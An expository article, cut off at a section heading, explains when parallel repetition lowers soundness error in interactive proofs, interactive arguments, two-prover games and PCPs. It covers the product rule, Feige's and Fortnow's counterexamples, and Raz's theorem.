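# When parallel repetition fails to reduce soundness error in interactive protocols

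## Interactive protocols, soundness error and the two ways to repeat

An interactive protocol is a set of rules by which one party, the verifier, questions another, the prover, to check the prover's claim. At the end, the verifier accepts or rejects. Because the verifier has little time and picks its questions at random, a prover with a false claim will sometimes pass by luck. The obvious remedy is to repeat the protocol with fresh questions and accept only if the prover passes every run. A prover who can pass one run with a false claim half the time should pass all of twenty runs about once in a million attempts.

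In parallel repetition, the verifier conducts all the runs at the same time. This saves time, but it also lets the prover see the questions from every run before answering any of them. Seeing them early doesn't help a single prover with unlimited computing power, so the chance of cheating falls exactly as it would if the runs were independent. The chance may not fall at all against a prover with limited computing power, and it falls more slowly than expected against two provers who cannot talk to each other.

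### A small protocol and its two errors

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and separately Babai, introduced interactive proofs in 1985. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, illustrate the idea with a taste test in which Marla claims that she can tell Coke from Pepsi. While she looks away, Arthur pours each drink into an unmarked cup and flips a coin to choose which goes on the left. Marla tastes both and says which is which. She is right every time if she can taste the difference, but only half the time if she can't, because she has to guess how the coin landed.

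The idea behind the taste test also works for graphs, which are sets of numbered points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by writing down the renumbering. Nobody knows a comparably short written proof that two graphs are not isomorphic, but an interactive proof needs only two messages. The verifier picks one of the two graphs at random, renumbers its points at random and sends the result. The prover guesses which graph the verifier picked, and the verifier accepts if the guess is right.

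If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with enough computing power can always tell which of them matches the scrambled copy. If they are isomorphic, a random scrambling of one has the same distribution as a random scrambling of the other. The prover then can't learn anything from the scrambled graph about which one the verifier chose, so every strategy succeeds with probability 1/2.

Completeness is the probability that an honest prover, who follows the protocol, makes the verifier accept a true claim. Soundness error is the highest probability with which any cheating prover of the allowed class can make the verifier accept a false claim. In the graph protocol, completeness is 1 and soundness error is 1/2. Arora and Barak point out that a cheater gains nothing by tossing coins, because at least one fixed outcome of those coins does as well as the average. We can therefore treat a cheater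 as a fixed plan that lists a reply for every possible conversation history.

Interactive protocols tolerate some soundness error because it lets them prove more claims. If the verifier tossed no coins, the prover could work out the whole conversation in advance and write it down, and the verifier could check the written version alone. Arora and Barak show that such protocols handle exactly the class NP, the claims that have short, quickly checkable written proofs. Requiring a soundness error of zero also limits protocols to NP. With coins and a little error, the class they handle grows to PSPACE, which contains all problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The verifier therefore accepts some error but tries to make it small.

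The conversation should also be short. The usual measure of length is the number of rounds, where each message in either direction is one round, so a question and its answer count as two. The University of Washington's lecture notes *Interactive Proofs and Arthur-Merlin Games* use this convention, under which the graph protocol has two rounds.

### Proofs and arguments, public and private coins

In the graph protocol, the bound of 1/2 holds against any prover, because the message doesn't contain the information a cheater would need. Many protocols are sound only against provers with limited computing power. Suppose a prover claims to hold the secret key to an encryption scheme, and the verifier tests this by encrypting a random bit and asking the prover to name it. Without the key, a prover with unlimited computing power could break the encryption and pass every time, but one that must finish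 in a reasonable time can do little better than guess if the encryption is secure.

Haitner's *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument* distinguishes interactive proofs from interactive arguments, as most of the literature does. An interactive proof is a protocol whose soundness holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. If soundness holds only against provers with bounded computing power, the protocol is an interactive argument. These provers are normally limited to polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps they take grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The encrypted-bit test has soundness error close to 1/2 as an argument but 1 as a proof, so it does not qualify as a proof.

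Protocols also differ in what the verifier hides. The graph protocol works only if the prover doesn't know which graph the verifier picked, because a prover who saw that choice could answer correctly whether or not the graphs were isomorphic. A protocol that relies on hiding the verifier's coins in this way is called private-coin. In a public-coin protocol, the verifier's messages consist of all its random coins and nothing else. Babai and Moran (1988) present the public-coin version as a game between King Arthur, whose moves are random, and the wizard Merlin, who always plays optimally and whom Arthur does not trust.

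Goldwasser and Sipser proved that hiding the verifier's coins makes little difference in interactive proofs, because any claim that has a private-coin proof also has a public-coin proof with at most two more rounds. To prove publicly that two graphs are not isomorphic, the prover shows that the collection of all graphs obtained by renumbering either one is large. If the two graphs have n points and no symmetries, this collection has n! members (the number of ways to order n points) when they are isomorphic and twice as many when they are not. The verifier picks a random hash function, which assigns each graph a short label, and a random target label. It then challenges the prover to produce a member of the collection with that label. Such a member is more likely to exist in a larger collection, and the verifier doesn't need to hide any of its coins.

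The equivalence covers only which claims have proofs. Public-coin and private-coin protocols can still differ in other ways, and for arguments, the choice between public and private coins strongly affects whether repetition reduces soundness error.

### Running the copies in sequence or side by side

In sequential repetition, the verifier starts each copy of the protocol only after the previous one ends. In parallel repetition, it runs k copies together. It sends its first messages for all k copies at once, the prover returns all k replies at once, and later rounds proceed the same way. Unless stated otherwise, the verifier accepts only if every copy accepts.

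*On parallel repetition of interactive proof systems* (Goldreich, 2025) defines a repeated verifier that draws k independent strings of random coins, one per copy. Its next message in copy j depends only on the coins for copy j and the prover's earlier replies in that copy. An honest prover also treats each copy separately, but a cheating prover need not. It receives the verifier's messages for all the copies together, and its reply in copy 3 may depend on what the verifier has just asked in copy 7.

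Parallel repetition is attractive because it adds no rounds. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız compare it with sequential repetition in a table in *On Parallel Repetition of PCPs*. Repeating a protocol t times either way multiplies the number of bits each side sends and the number of coins the verifier tosses by t, but only sequential repetition also multiplies the number of rounds by t. Forty copies of the graph protocol take eighty messages in sequence and two in parallel.

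Fewer rounds mean less waiting, but there are also theoretical reasons to want them. Babai and Moran observe that an ordinary written proof can convince later readers, while an interactive one normally convinces only the verifier who tossed the coins. A two-round public-coin proof comes close to convincing later readers too. If people could agree on a certified random string, such as the output of a Geiger counter, that string could replace Arthur's opening move, and Merlin's reply would be worth recording for later readers. This no longer works if Arthur has to move again after Merlin.

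Their main theorem also relies on parallel play. It states that a public-coin proof with 2t rounds can be reduced to t rounds, for any t of at least 2. The proof swaps the order of some of Arthur's and Merlin's moves, which gives Merlin an advantage. To keep the protocol sound despite that advantage, they first shrink the error by having the players play many copies of the game at once. Sequential repetition would also have shrunk the error, but it would have added rounds, which the theorem aims to remove.

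Sequential repetition, by contrast, reliably reduces soundness error. Suppose one copy of the protocol has soundness error e. The verifier tosses fresh coins for each copy, so whatever happened earlier, a cheating prover passes the next copy with probability at most e. It therefore passes all k copies with probability at most e^k. The same reasoning covers arguments, because a polynomial-time prover that has played the earlier copies is still a polynomial-time prover when it plays the next. In *An Efficient Parallel Repetition Theorem*, Håstad, Pass and colleagues treat this exponential decrease as well known for both proofs and arguments.

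In parallel repetition, the reasoning fails because it relies on fresh coins. The prover sees a question in copy 2 before it commits to an answer in copy 1, so that answer may depend on the question. Learning that copy 1 accepted can then give us information about copy 2, and the probability of success in copy 2, given success in copy 1, may exceed e.

A cheater would like to exploit this by making its wins coincide. Suppose it wins each of two copies half the time. If the wins are independent, it wins both a quarter of the time. If it could arrange to win both or lose both, it would win both half the time, and the second copy would not reduce the error at all. This problem does not arise when independent tests are repeated on a fixed object. Babai and Moran give the example of a 300-digit number that passes a thousand independent random primality tests, each of which would expose a composite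 number with probability greater than one half. Because the number is fixed and the tests are independent, the probability that a composite number passes them all is below 2 to the power −1000. A prover, however, can adjust its behaviour in one copy to the others, so the product rule, which says that k copies reduce an error of e to e to the power k, needs a proof.

### Why the product rule holds for one unlimited prover

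For a single prover of unlimited power, the rule holds exactly. If p is the highest probability with which any prover can make the verifier accept in one copy, then the highest probability with which any prover can make it accept in all of k parallel copies is pᵏ. Goldreich calls the result folklore and gives a full proof, which first appeared in his 1998 book.

A prover who plays its best single-copy strategy independently in each copy wins them all with probability pᵏ, so P is at least pᵏ. It remains to prove that no joint strategy does better. Goldreich warns against simply assuming that the best joint strategy consists of separate best strategies, since this is false for provers with limited computing power and for protocols with several provers.

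The proof treats the protocol as a game in which the verifier's moves are a matter of chance. Draw the game as a tree. The starting point is the root, each branch is a possible message, and each position in the tree is a possible history of the conversation. Now attach a value to every position, beginning at the end and working back:

- A finished conversation has value 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects.
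- Where the verifier is about to speak, the value is the average of the values of the positions that may follow, each weighted by its probability.
- Where the prover is about to speak, the value is the largest of the values of the positions that may follow.

The value of a position is then the probability that the verifier accepts if the prover plays optimally from that point on, and the value of the root is p.

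With private coins, the calculation needs one adjustment, because whether the verifier accepts may depend on coins that never appear in the conversation. Goldreich handles this by having the verifier reveal all its coins in an imaginary extra message after the last real one. Each history is compatible with some set of coin strings, and the average weights each possible next message by the share of that set that leads to it. The prover cannot act on the imaginary message, so its options stay the same. In the graph protocol with isomorphic graphs, the scrambled graph is equally compatible with both choices the verifier might have made, so the average over the hidden coins is 1/2 whichever graph the prover names. The maximum over the prover's answers is therefore 1/2, and averaging over all the scrambled graphs the verifier might have sent gives 1/2 at the root.

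In the tree for k parallel copies, each position is a list of k positions, one from each copy's own tree. Its value is the product of the k separate values, which we can prove by working backwards from the last message.

At the end of the game, the claim holds because the decision rule makes the repeated verifier accept exactly when every copy accepts, and a product of zeros and ones is 1 exactly when every factor is 1.

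Suppose the claim holds for every position one message later, and it is the verifier's turn. For simplicity, take two copies. The verifier's possible messages lead to positions with values x₁, x₂ and so on in copy 1, and y₁, y₂ and so on in copy 2. The two copies use independent coins, so the probability of each pair of messages is the product of their separate probabilities. The average of the products x·y is therefore the average of the x's times the average of the y's, which is the product of the two copies' separate values.

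Suppose instead that it is the prover's turn. It chooses a pair of replies, one for each copy, and can base the choice on everything that has happened in both copies. If its options in copy 1 lead to positions worth 0.3 and 0.6, and its options in copy 2 to positions worth 0.5 and 0.2, the four possible pairs are worth 0.15, 0.06, 0.30 and 0.12. The best pair combines the best reply in each copy and is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The same holds for any nonnegative numbers, because raising one factor never lowers the product. This is the one place in the proof where linking the copies might have helped the prover, but every linked choice is still one of the available pairs, and none is worth more than the pair of separately best replies.

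Repeating this step for each earlier message gives a value of pᵏ at the root. A cheater passes two parallel copies of the graph protocol with probability exactly 1/4, and twenty copies with probability 1/2²⁰, a little under one in a million. Goldreich notes that if the verifier runs the copies on different inputs, the same induction gives the product of their separate soundness errors.

The proof uses three facts about the situation, each at a definite step.

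Taking the maximum at each of the prover's positions assumes a single prover who sees everything and can choose a different pair of replies for every joint history. Two provers who each see only their own questions cannot do this, because each must give the same answer in all histories that look the same to it. They therefore cannot optimise each position separately, and the product rule fails for them.

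The values are defined for a prover with unlimited computing power, since finding the best reply may take far too long for any real one. This is harmless for a proof, because a bound on the strongest possible cheater also holds for every weaker one. For an argument, the theorem is still true but useless. In the encrypted-bit test, an unlimited prover wins one copy with certainty, so p and pᵏ are both 1. The relevant quantity is the best success rate among polynomial-time provers, which does not obey the backward recursion because a fast prover may be unable to find the best reply even though one exists. *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments* (2025) treats it as settled that parallel repetition reduces the error exponentially for proofs, whose soundness is statistical, but does not always reduce it for arguments.

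The averaging step assumes that the verifier chooses its coins independently for each copy. If it used the same coins for all twenty copies of the graph protocol, the prover could guess once, repeat that guess in every copy and win all of them with probability 1/2.

### What unanimity costs an honest prover

The product rule also applies to honest provers. In the graph protocol completeness is 1, so an honest prover passes any number of copies. Many protocols have lower completeness. If an honest prover convinces the verifier with probability 0.9 in one copy, it passes twenty copies with probability 0.9²⁰, which is about 0.12. Repetition then makes the verifier very hard to fool, but the verifier also rejects honest provers about 88% of the time.

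In Arora and Barak's version of the public-coin protocol for graphs, the parameters can be such that an honest prover finds a graph with the target label between 37.5% and 50% of the time, while a cheating prover does so at most 25% of the time. A verifier that ran twenty copies and required all of them to accept would then reject almost every prover, honest or not. Requiring a simple majority would also work poorly, because even an honest prover may succeed in fewer than half the copies. With these parameters, Arora and Barak's verifier accepts when at least 30% of the copies accept, a threshold between the two provers' success rates.

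A verifier that accepts when at least a set number of copies accept is a threshold verifier. Suppose the honest success rate is 0.9, the soundness error is 0.5, and a cheater can do no better than play each copy separately. The trade-off then looks like this:

| Copies | Copies that must accept | Honest prover passes | Cheater passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | about 12% | about 1 in a million |
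| 20 | 15 | about 99% | about 2% |
| 100 | 75 | all but about 4 in a million | about 3 in ten million |

Tolerating failures weakens the check for any given number of copies, so the verifier compensates by running more of them. Running the extra copies in parallel requires more communication and more random coins but adds no rounds.

Babai and Moran used a threshold from the start, with Merlin winning the parallel game if he wins on more than half of the boards. If the chance of error on one board is below 1/3 in either direction, they show that the chance of error on k boards is at most 0.9428 to the power k, so 235 boards are enough to bring it down to one in a million. Requiring Merlin to win on every board would reduce a soundness error of 1/3 to that level with only 13 boards, but a truthful Merlin who wins each board with probability 2/3 would then lose more than 99% of the time.

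The table and the bound of Babai and Moran both rely on the assumption that a cheater facing a threshold does best by playing every copy separately. This does not follow directly from the product rule, because a strategy that doesn't help to win every copy might still help to win most of them. Goldreich states the majority case as a conjecture. The backward induction confirms it for every threshold if the product is replaced by another formula. Each joint position is assigned the probability that enough copies would accept if each accepted independently with a chance equal to its own separate value. With the other copies' values fixed, this probability is linear in any one copy's value, so averaging over the verifier's independent messages works as before. It also never falls when one copy's value rises, so the prover's best joint reply is again the best reply in each copy. The maximum is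 therefore the binomial probability of getting at least the required number of successes in independent trials.

This behaviour depends on the messages being classical. *Parallel Repetition of Prover-Verifier Quantum Interactions* (2012) contains an example of a protocol with quantum messages where it does not hold.

Goldreich's own proof of the majority bound uses only the product rule for unanimous acceptance, not the conjecture. The first case is a soundness error e below 1/4. If a majority of m copies accept, then some set of m/2 copies all accept. By the product rule, the probability that all copies in a given set of that size accept is at most e^(m/2). There are fewer than 2ᵐ such sets, so a majority accepts with probability at most (2√e)ᵐ, which shrinks exponentially in m because 2√e is less than 1.

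For errors between 1/4 and 1/2 this count of sets is too crude, and Goldreich instead uses a 1997 theorem of Panconesi and Srinivasan. The usual bounds on how far a sum of random outcomes can rise above its average require the outcomes to be independent. The theorem allows any dependence as long as, for every group of outcomes, the chance that all of them are successes is at most the product of separate bounds, one for each outcome. A cheating prover who links the copies makes their outcomes dependent, but the product rule, applied to each group of copies, shows that they meet this condition. If the soundness error of one copy is at most 1/2 − d, the chance that a majority of m copies accept a false claim is at most e^(−2d²m), where e now stands for the base of natural logarithms. For an error of 1/3 this gives one in a million at 249 copies, close to the figure from Babai and Moran's bound.

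## Two separated provers: the 1988 claim and the games that refute it

A single prover with unlimited power gains nothing from seeing all the questions at once. Some protocols instead divide the questions between two provers who cannot talk to each other, and the product rule fails for these protocols. Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced them in 1988, mainly for use in cryptography. *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, by Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, compares the provers to two suspects whom the police question in separate rooms. Innocent suspects can corroborate each other's stories without communicating, which makes them more convincing than they would be together.

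Adding a second prover lets the verifier check many more claims. With one prover, it can check the claims in PSPACE. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that with two, it can check every claim in NEXP, the class of claims that have proofs of up to exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time.

### Games, strategies and value

If the verifier asks each prover one question and receives one answer from each, the protocol is a two-prover game. O'Donnell and Chen (2005), in *Label Cover and 2-Prover 1-Round Game*, specify a game by four things:

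- a set of questions for each prover;
- a set of possible answers;
- a probability distribution over pairs of questions (x, y);
- a rule that decides, for any questions x and y and answers a and b, whether the provers win.

The provers know all four in advance and can agree on a plan. The verifier then draws a pair (x, y) and sends x to prover 1 and y to prover 2. Each prover's answer can depend only on the question it receives, so a strategy is a pair of functions, one for each prover. The value of the game is the highest winning probability of any strategy. When the claim is false, the value is the soundness error. In the literature on two-prover games, a question and its answer usually count together as one round, so these are called one-round games.

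Holenstein points out in *Parallel Repetition* (2009) that the provers can't raise the value by tossing coins together beforehand, for the same reason that a single cheating prover gains nothing from tossing coins.

To repeat the game k times in parallel, the verifier draws k question pairs (x, y) independently. It sends all the x's to prover 1 and all the y's to prover 2, and the provers win only if their answers win every copy. Prover 1's answer in copy 3 may depend on any of the questions it received, but not on prover 2's questions.

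Let v be the value of one copy. The provers can play their best single-copy strategy separately in each copy, which wins all k with probability vᵏ. They can't win all k with probability greater than v, because they would have to win the first copy, and the questions in the other copies don't help them do that. Chiesa and colleagues prove this by fixing the other questions at the values that suit the provers best, which leaves a strategy for a single copy that wins with probability at most v. The value of k copies therefore lies between vᵏ and v, and under the product rule, it equals vᵏ.

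### The 1988 argument and its correction

In 1988, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser claimed that two provers can prove in one round anything a single prover can prove interactively in any number of rounds, and that three provers can prove in two rounds anything that several provers can prove. Both arguments relied on running copies of a protocol in parallel to reduce its error without adding rounds. The researchers took for granted that the copies would behave independently, as they do for a single prover, provided that the provers could not use the protocol to communicate with each other.

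Fortnow published a counterexample in his 1989 doctoral thesis. In the 1994 journal version of the 1988 paper, Fortnow and colleagues reprint the counterexample, call their earlier assumption "fallacious" and describe the two results as "(unproven) claims". By then, Cai, Condon, Lipton, Lapidot, Shamir, Feige and Lovász had proved more than the 1988 paper announced. Their series of papers showed that every claim in NEXP has a one-round proof with two provers and exponentially small error. Their proofs rely on special properties of the protocol of Babai, Fortnow and Lund, so the assumption remains false for protocols in general.

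Later accounts differ on whether the product rule was claimed or conjectured in 1988. O'Donnell and Chen write that Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser "claimed" it, while Holenstein writes that it was "first conjectured" and cites the 1994 article. The three researchers themselves say that they claimed the two results about rounds and assumed the product rule in proving them.

The 1994 article also left open whether the error must shrink exponentially with the number of copies. Raz proved in 1995 that it does for two provers, though often more slowly than the product rule predicts.

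### Feige's agreement game

Feige's 1991 counterexample is simpler and more extreme than Fortnow's. The verifier tosses two fair coins and sends one result to each prover as a bit. Each prover answers by naming one of the provers and a bit, for example "prover 1 received 0". They win if they give the same answer and it is true.

The provers can win half the time by both always answering about prover 1's bit. Prover 1 reports the bit it received, and prover 2 always answers "prover 1 received 0", so they win whenever that bit is 0.

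No strategy does better, and the course note *Feige's Noninteractive Agreement (NA) 2P1R game* gives a short proof. If each prover always talks about the other, their answers never match, so they never win. At least one prover must therefore talk about itself for at least one value of its bit. By symmetry, we can suppose that prover 1 answers "prover 1 received 0" whenever it receives 0.

For any fixed bit that prover 2 receives, its answer is also fixed, while prover 1's bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. If prover 2's answer is "prover 1 received 0", it is false whenever prover 1 received 1. If prover 2 gives any other answer, the two answers differ whenever prover 1 received 0. The provers therefore lose at least half the time whichever bit prover 2 receives, and the value of the game is 1/2.

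In two parallel copies, prover 1 receives the bits a₁ and a₂, and prover 2 receives b₁ and b₂. They agree to answer about prover 1's bit, a₁, in copy 1 and about prover 2's bit, b₂, in copy 2. Prover 1 knows a₁ but not b₂, and prover 2 knows b₂ but not a₁, so both guess that the two bits are equal. Prover 1 therefore gives the value a₁ in both copies, and prover 2 gives b₂ in both.

| a₁ | b₂ | Value prover 1 gives in both copies | Value prover 2 gives in both copies | Result |
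|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | They win both |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | They lose both |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | They lose both |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | They win both |

The two bits are equal half the time, so this strategy wins both copies with probability 1/2. Two copies can't have a higher value than one, so their value is exactly 1/2, and playing the game twice in parallel doesn't reduce the provers' chance of fooling the verifier. The product rule predicts a value of 1/4.

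For any even number k of copies, the provers can group the copies in pairs and use the same strategy on each pair, which wins every copy with probability (1/2)^(k/2). O'Donnell and Chen report that Feige proved this optimal. The error shrinks exponentially, but the verifier needs forty copies to reduce it to about one in a million, rather than the twenty predicted by the product rule.

### Fortnow's game

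In Fortnow's game the verifier again sends each prover a random bit, but each prover now replies with a single bit. For each prover, the verifier computes the OR of the bit it sent and the bit it received. The provers win if the two results differ.

A prover can choose its result only when it receives 0, because receiving 1 makes its result 1 whatever it answers. If both provers choose 0 whenever they receive 0, they win exactly when their questions differ, which is half the time. If one of them chooses 1 instead, its result is always 1, so they can win only when the other receives 0, which is again half the time. The value is therefore 1/2.

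For two copies, Fortnow and colleagues give a strategy in which each prover answers 0 in both copies if both of its questions are 0, and 1 in both copies otherwise. Each prover's results are then either two 0s or two 1s. The provers win both copies when exactly one of them has received two 0s, which happens with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8, more than the 1/4 given by the product rule.

In an appendix, Holenstein simplifies the game by removing the pair of questions that the provers can't win. The verifier now chooses (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0), each with probability 1/3. If one prover receives 1, the other has to answer 0. If both receive 0, exactly one of them has to answer 1. The provers win two of the three cases by always answering 0. They can't win all three, because a prover that receives 0 doesn't know what the other received. To win (0, 1) and (1, 0), both provers must answer 0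 when they receive 0, but then they lose (0, 0), so the value of the game is 2/3.

For two copies, each prover answers copy 1 with its question from copy 2, and copy 2 with its question from copy 1. Each prover's result is then the same in both copies, because it depends on the same two bits. The provers win both copies when exactly one of them receives two 0s, which happens in six of the nine equally likely combinations of questions. They therefore win both copies with probability 2/3, the same as for one copy.

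This version also shows that 3/8 is the provers' highest chance of winning two copies of the original game. In the original, each copy has a 3/4 chance of avoiding the unwinnable pair, and when it does, it is identical to Holenstein's version. The value of one copy is therefore 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, and the value of two copies is (3/4)² × 2/3 = 3/8. The error of the original game must also fall exponentially, because the provers can win n copies only if all of them avoid the unwinnable pair, which happens with probability (3/4)ⁿ.

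Holenstein shows that in this game the provers' limited means of coordinating have nothing to do with these numbers. Let p be the probability that prover 1 answers 0 when it receives 0, and q the same probability for prover 2. The provers win on questions (0, 1) with probability at most p, on (1, 0) with probability at most q, and on (0, 0) with probability at most (1 − p) + (1 − q). These bounds add up to 2, so the average over the three cases is at most 2/3 for any p and q. The argument requires only that neither prover's behaviour depends on the other's question, so it also covers provers who share entangled quantum particles, which can link their answers in ways that shared coins can't. *Guess Your Neighbor's Input* (Schmidt, Storgaard and colleagues, 2025) proves that such particles do help in a version of Feige's game with three possible answers per player.

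### How the provers make their wins coincide

The product rule would hold for two copies if winning the first never raised the chance of winning the second above v, but under the strategies described earlier, provers who win the first copy always win the second.

The provers achieve this without improving their chance of winning either copy alone. In copy 1 of Feige's game, prover 2 has to guess a₁, and it guesses b₂. Since b₂ is an independent coin toss, the guess is right half the time, as it would be if prover 2 always guessed 0. But it is now right exactly when a₁ equals b₂, which is also exactly when prover 1's guess in copy 2 is right. Each copy requires only one guess, so the provers win both copies or lose both.

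In Fortnow's original game, the provers even give up some wins to do this:

| Game | Best chance in one copy | Chance of winning each copy under the joint strategy | Chance of winning both | Product rule for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feige's game | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Fortnow's original game | 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Holenstein's version of it | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/9 |

Provers who played the two copies of Fortnow's game separately would win one copy on average. With the joint strategy they win only three quarters of a copy on average, but they always win both copies or neither. This helps them because the verifier accepts only if they win both.

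A single prover can't use this trick, even when it has to guess blindly. In the graph protocol, only the verifier has seen the coins that a cheater has to guess, so linking the guesses can't make them succeed together more often than chance. In Feige's game, one prover has to guess a bit that the other prover knows and can use in choosing its own guess. Neither prover learns anything about the other's questions, but the success of each guess depends on both provers' bits, so they can plan for the guesses to succeed together.

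### Repeating a written proof can increase the error

With two provers, extra copies at worst have no effect. Chiesa and colleagues found that with probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs), extra copies can make the verifier easier to fool. A PCP is a string of symbols that the prover must write in full before the verifier randomly chooses a few places to read.

Their main example is a proof that a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The string lists a colour for each point. The verifier picks a random line, reads the colours at its two ends, and accepts if they differ. If the graph has m lines and no valid colouring, every string assigns the same colour to both ends of at least one line, so the verifier accepts with probability at most (m − 1)/m.

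The verifier could check the same string t times with fresh random lines. This would raise the error to the power t, as the product rule predicts, but the verifier would have to read t times as many places. Parallel repetition keeps the number of places at two by using a longer string. For two copies, the string has an entry of two colours for every pair of points. The verifier picks two random lines, then reads the entry for their lower-numbered points and the entry for their higher-numbered points. It accepts if the first colours in the two entries differ and the second colours also differ.

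An honest prover fills in each entry from a single valid colouring. A cheating prover can write entries that don't correspond to any colouring, because it can choose a point's colour based on the other point in the same entry.

A graph with four points, numbered 1 to 4, and a line between every two of them has six lines and needs four colours, so with one copy the best cheating string passes with probability 5/6. For two copies, the cheater starts from a colouring that gives point 1 colour 0, point 2 colour 1, and points 3 and 4 colour 2. Only the line between points 3 and 4 is bad. On every other line, the lower-numbered point has the lower colour. In each entry, the cheater writes the lowest colour among the points named there twice. The entry for the lower-numbered points then contains a lower colour than the entry for the higher-numbered points, unless the verifier picked the bad line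 in both copies. That happens with probability 1/36, so the string passes with probability 35/36.

With t copies, the error is exactly 1 − 1/6ᵗ. A cheater fails only if every copy picks the bad line, so each additional copy makes failure six times less likely. Chiesa and colleagues show that the error of this check tends to 1 for every graph with no valid three-colouring, including those where every colouring breaks a large share of the lines. They also prove that adding copies never reduces the error for a wider class of problems, in which every constraint applies the same test.

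For two-prover games, we could rule out any increase by fixing the questions in the other copies and treating what remained as a strategy for one copy. This doesn't work for the written proof. Suppose we fix the line in copy 2 to join points 1 and 2. The verifier then reads the entry for points 3 and 1 when point 3 is the lower-numbered point in copy 1, and the entry for points 3 and 2 when it is the higher-numbered point. The two entries can give point 3 different colours, so what remains is not a string for one copy.

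The cheater in effect turns one string into two separate provers. If the verifier asked one prover for the colour of the lower-numbered point and another for the colour of the higher-numbered point, the first could always answer 0 and the second always 1, and they would pass every time without any valid colouring. A single copy of the written proof prevents this because a point such as point 2 has only one colour in the string, yet it is the higher-numbered point on one line and the lower-numbered point on others. In the longer string, an entry that includes point 1 can only be for lower-numbered points. As the number of copies grows, at least one of the chosen lines almost certainly touches point 1, so the cheater can write different colours for the two roles and nearly always pass.

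A PCP can be turned into a game in which each of the verifier's queries goes to a different prover, with no check that the provers agree. Chiesa and colleagues proved in general that parallel repetition of the PCP drives the error to zero exactly when the provers in this game can't win with certainty.

The same researchers also propose a repair in which the verifier checks that any point appearing in more than one copy has the same colour each time. The verifier does no further reading and uses no extra coins. For a PCP with error e, the error of t copies is then at most a constant times eᵗ, where the constant depends on the PCP and the claim but not on t. The constant in their proof is large, and they leave open whether it can be reduced.

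## Raz's theorem: why the cheating probability still falls exponentially

Two copies of Feige's agreement game are no harder to win than one, but the provers' chance of winning every copy still halves with each further pair. In the early 1990s, nobody knew whether all two-prover games behave similarly. Feige and Lovász conjectured that the value of k copies falls exponentially in k whenever one copy has value below 1. Verbitsky proved that the value at least tends to zero. Feige and Kilian proved a polynomial decrease for a special class called projection games, as *Parallel Repetition of Entangled Games* (2010) recounts. Raz then proved the conjecture for all two-prover games, and his full proof appeared in *A parallel repetition theorem* (1998).

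### What the theorem guarantees

Raz's survey *Parallel Repetition of Two Prover Games* states the theorem for a game of value at most 1 − ε, where ε is above 0 and at most 1/2. The value of k parallel copies is then at most

(1 − ε^c)^(Ω(k/s)).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ε is the gap between the game's value and 1. However the provers play, they lose a single copy with probability at least ε.
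- s is the answer length, the number of bits it takes to write down one answer from each prover. It equals log₂ of the number of possible pairs of answers. (Raz adds 1 to this, which affects only the constant.)
- c is a fixed number, the same for every game. Raz's 1998 proof gives c = 32, and Holenstein's later proof gives c = 3.
- Ω(k/s) means at least some fixed positive constant times k/s.

The number of possible questions doesn't appear, so the verifier can draw its questions from an enormous set without weakening the bound.

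Raz's theorem provides the guarantee that the 1988 argument needed, that enough parallel copies will reduce the error of any two-prover game the provers can't win with certainty. The verifier needs at most a constant times (s/ε^c) × log(1/δ) copies to reduce the error to δ.

Raz's theorem gives a weaker guarantee than the product rule, under which about (1/ε) × log(1/δ) copies would be enough, however long the answers were. The number of copies that is enough under the theorem can be far larger, but it also grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, because the cheating probability still falls exponentially.

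### The chance of winning one more copy

The chance that any joint strategy wins all k copies is the chance that it wins one copy, times the chance that it wins a second given that it won the first, times the chance that it wins a third given that it won both, and so on. The copies can be taken in any order. In *An Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition via CSP Inverse Theorems*, Bhangale, Braverman and colleagues (2025) describe this product as the starting point of the standard proofs.

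Some of these factors equal 1 in Feige's game, where winning copy 1 guarantees winning copy 2. But when the provers play many copies in pairs, winning copies 1 and 2 doesn't help them with copy 3, which they still win only half the time. Raz similarly proved for every game that, whichever copies the provers have already won, at least one of the others is still almost as hard as the game on its own, unless winning those copies was already extremely unlikely.

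The speed of the decay depends on how unlikely the earlier wins can be while this claim still holds. Raz and Holenstein prove the claim even when the probability of those wins is exponentially small in k, which gives exponential decay. A newer proof by Bhangale and colleagues uses different tools and also covers some games with more than two provers. It works only when the earlier wins are much more likely, so its bound for two provers falls extremely slowly, as one over a repeated logarithm of k.

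Holenstein proves the claim by turning a strategy for many copies into a strategy for one. The two provers receive questions x and y for a single game and pretend that it is copy j of a k-copy game in which they have already won m other copies. Prover 1 puts x in position j of a list and makes up the other k − 1 questions on its side. Prover 2 does the same with y. Each then gives the answer the k-copy strategy would give in copy j.

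If the invented lists had exactly the distribution that real lists have when the provers win those m copies, the provers would win the single game as often as the joint strategy wins copy j after m wins. Statistical distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the invented and real distributions are at distance δ, the provers' probability of winning the single game falls by at most δ. No strategy wins the single game with probability above its value v, so the probability of winning copy j after the m wins is at most v + δ.

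If we didn't condition on earlier wins, the provers could easily invent the lists by using shared coin tosses to draw the other k − 1 question pairs, with each prover keeping its own half. Conditioning on wins makes this hard, because whether the provers win a copy depends on the questions both of them received, possibly including those in copy j.

In Feige's game, for example, the provers win copy 1 exactly when prover 1's bit in copy 1 equals prover 2's bit in copy 2. To imitate copy 2 after a win in copy 1, prover 1 would have to invent a bit equal to prover 2's real question, which prover 1 doesn't know. If it could do this, the provers would always win a game whose value is 1/2. The proof therefore has to show that there is a copy for which the provers can invent the missing questions.

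### Earlier wins barely change most questions

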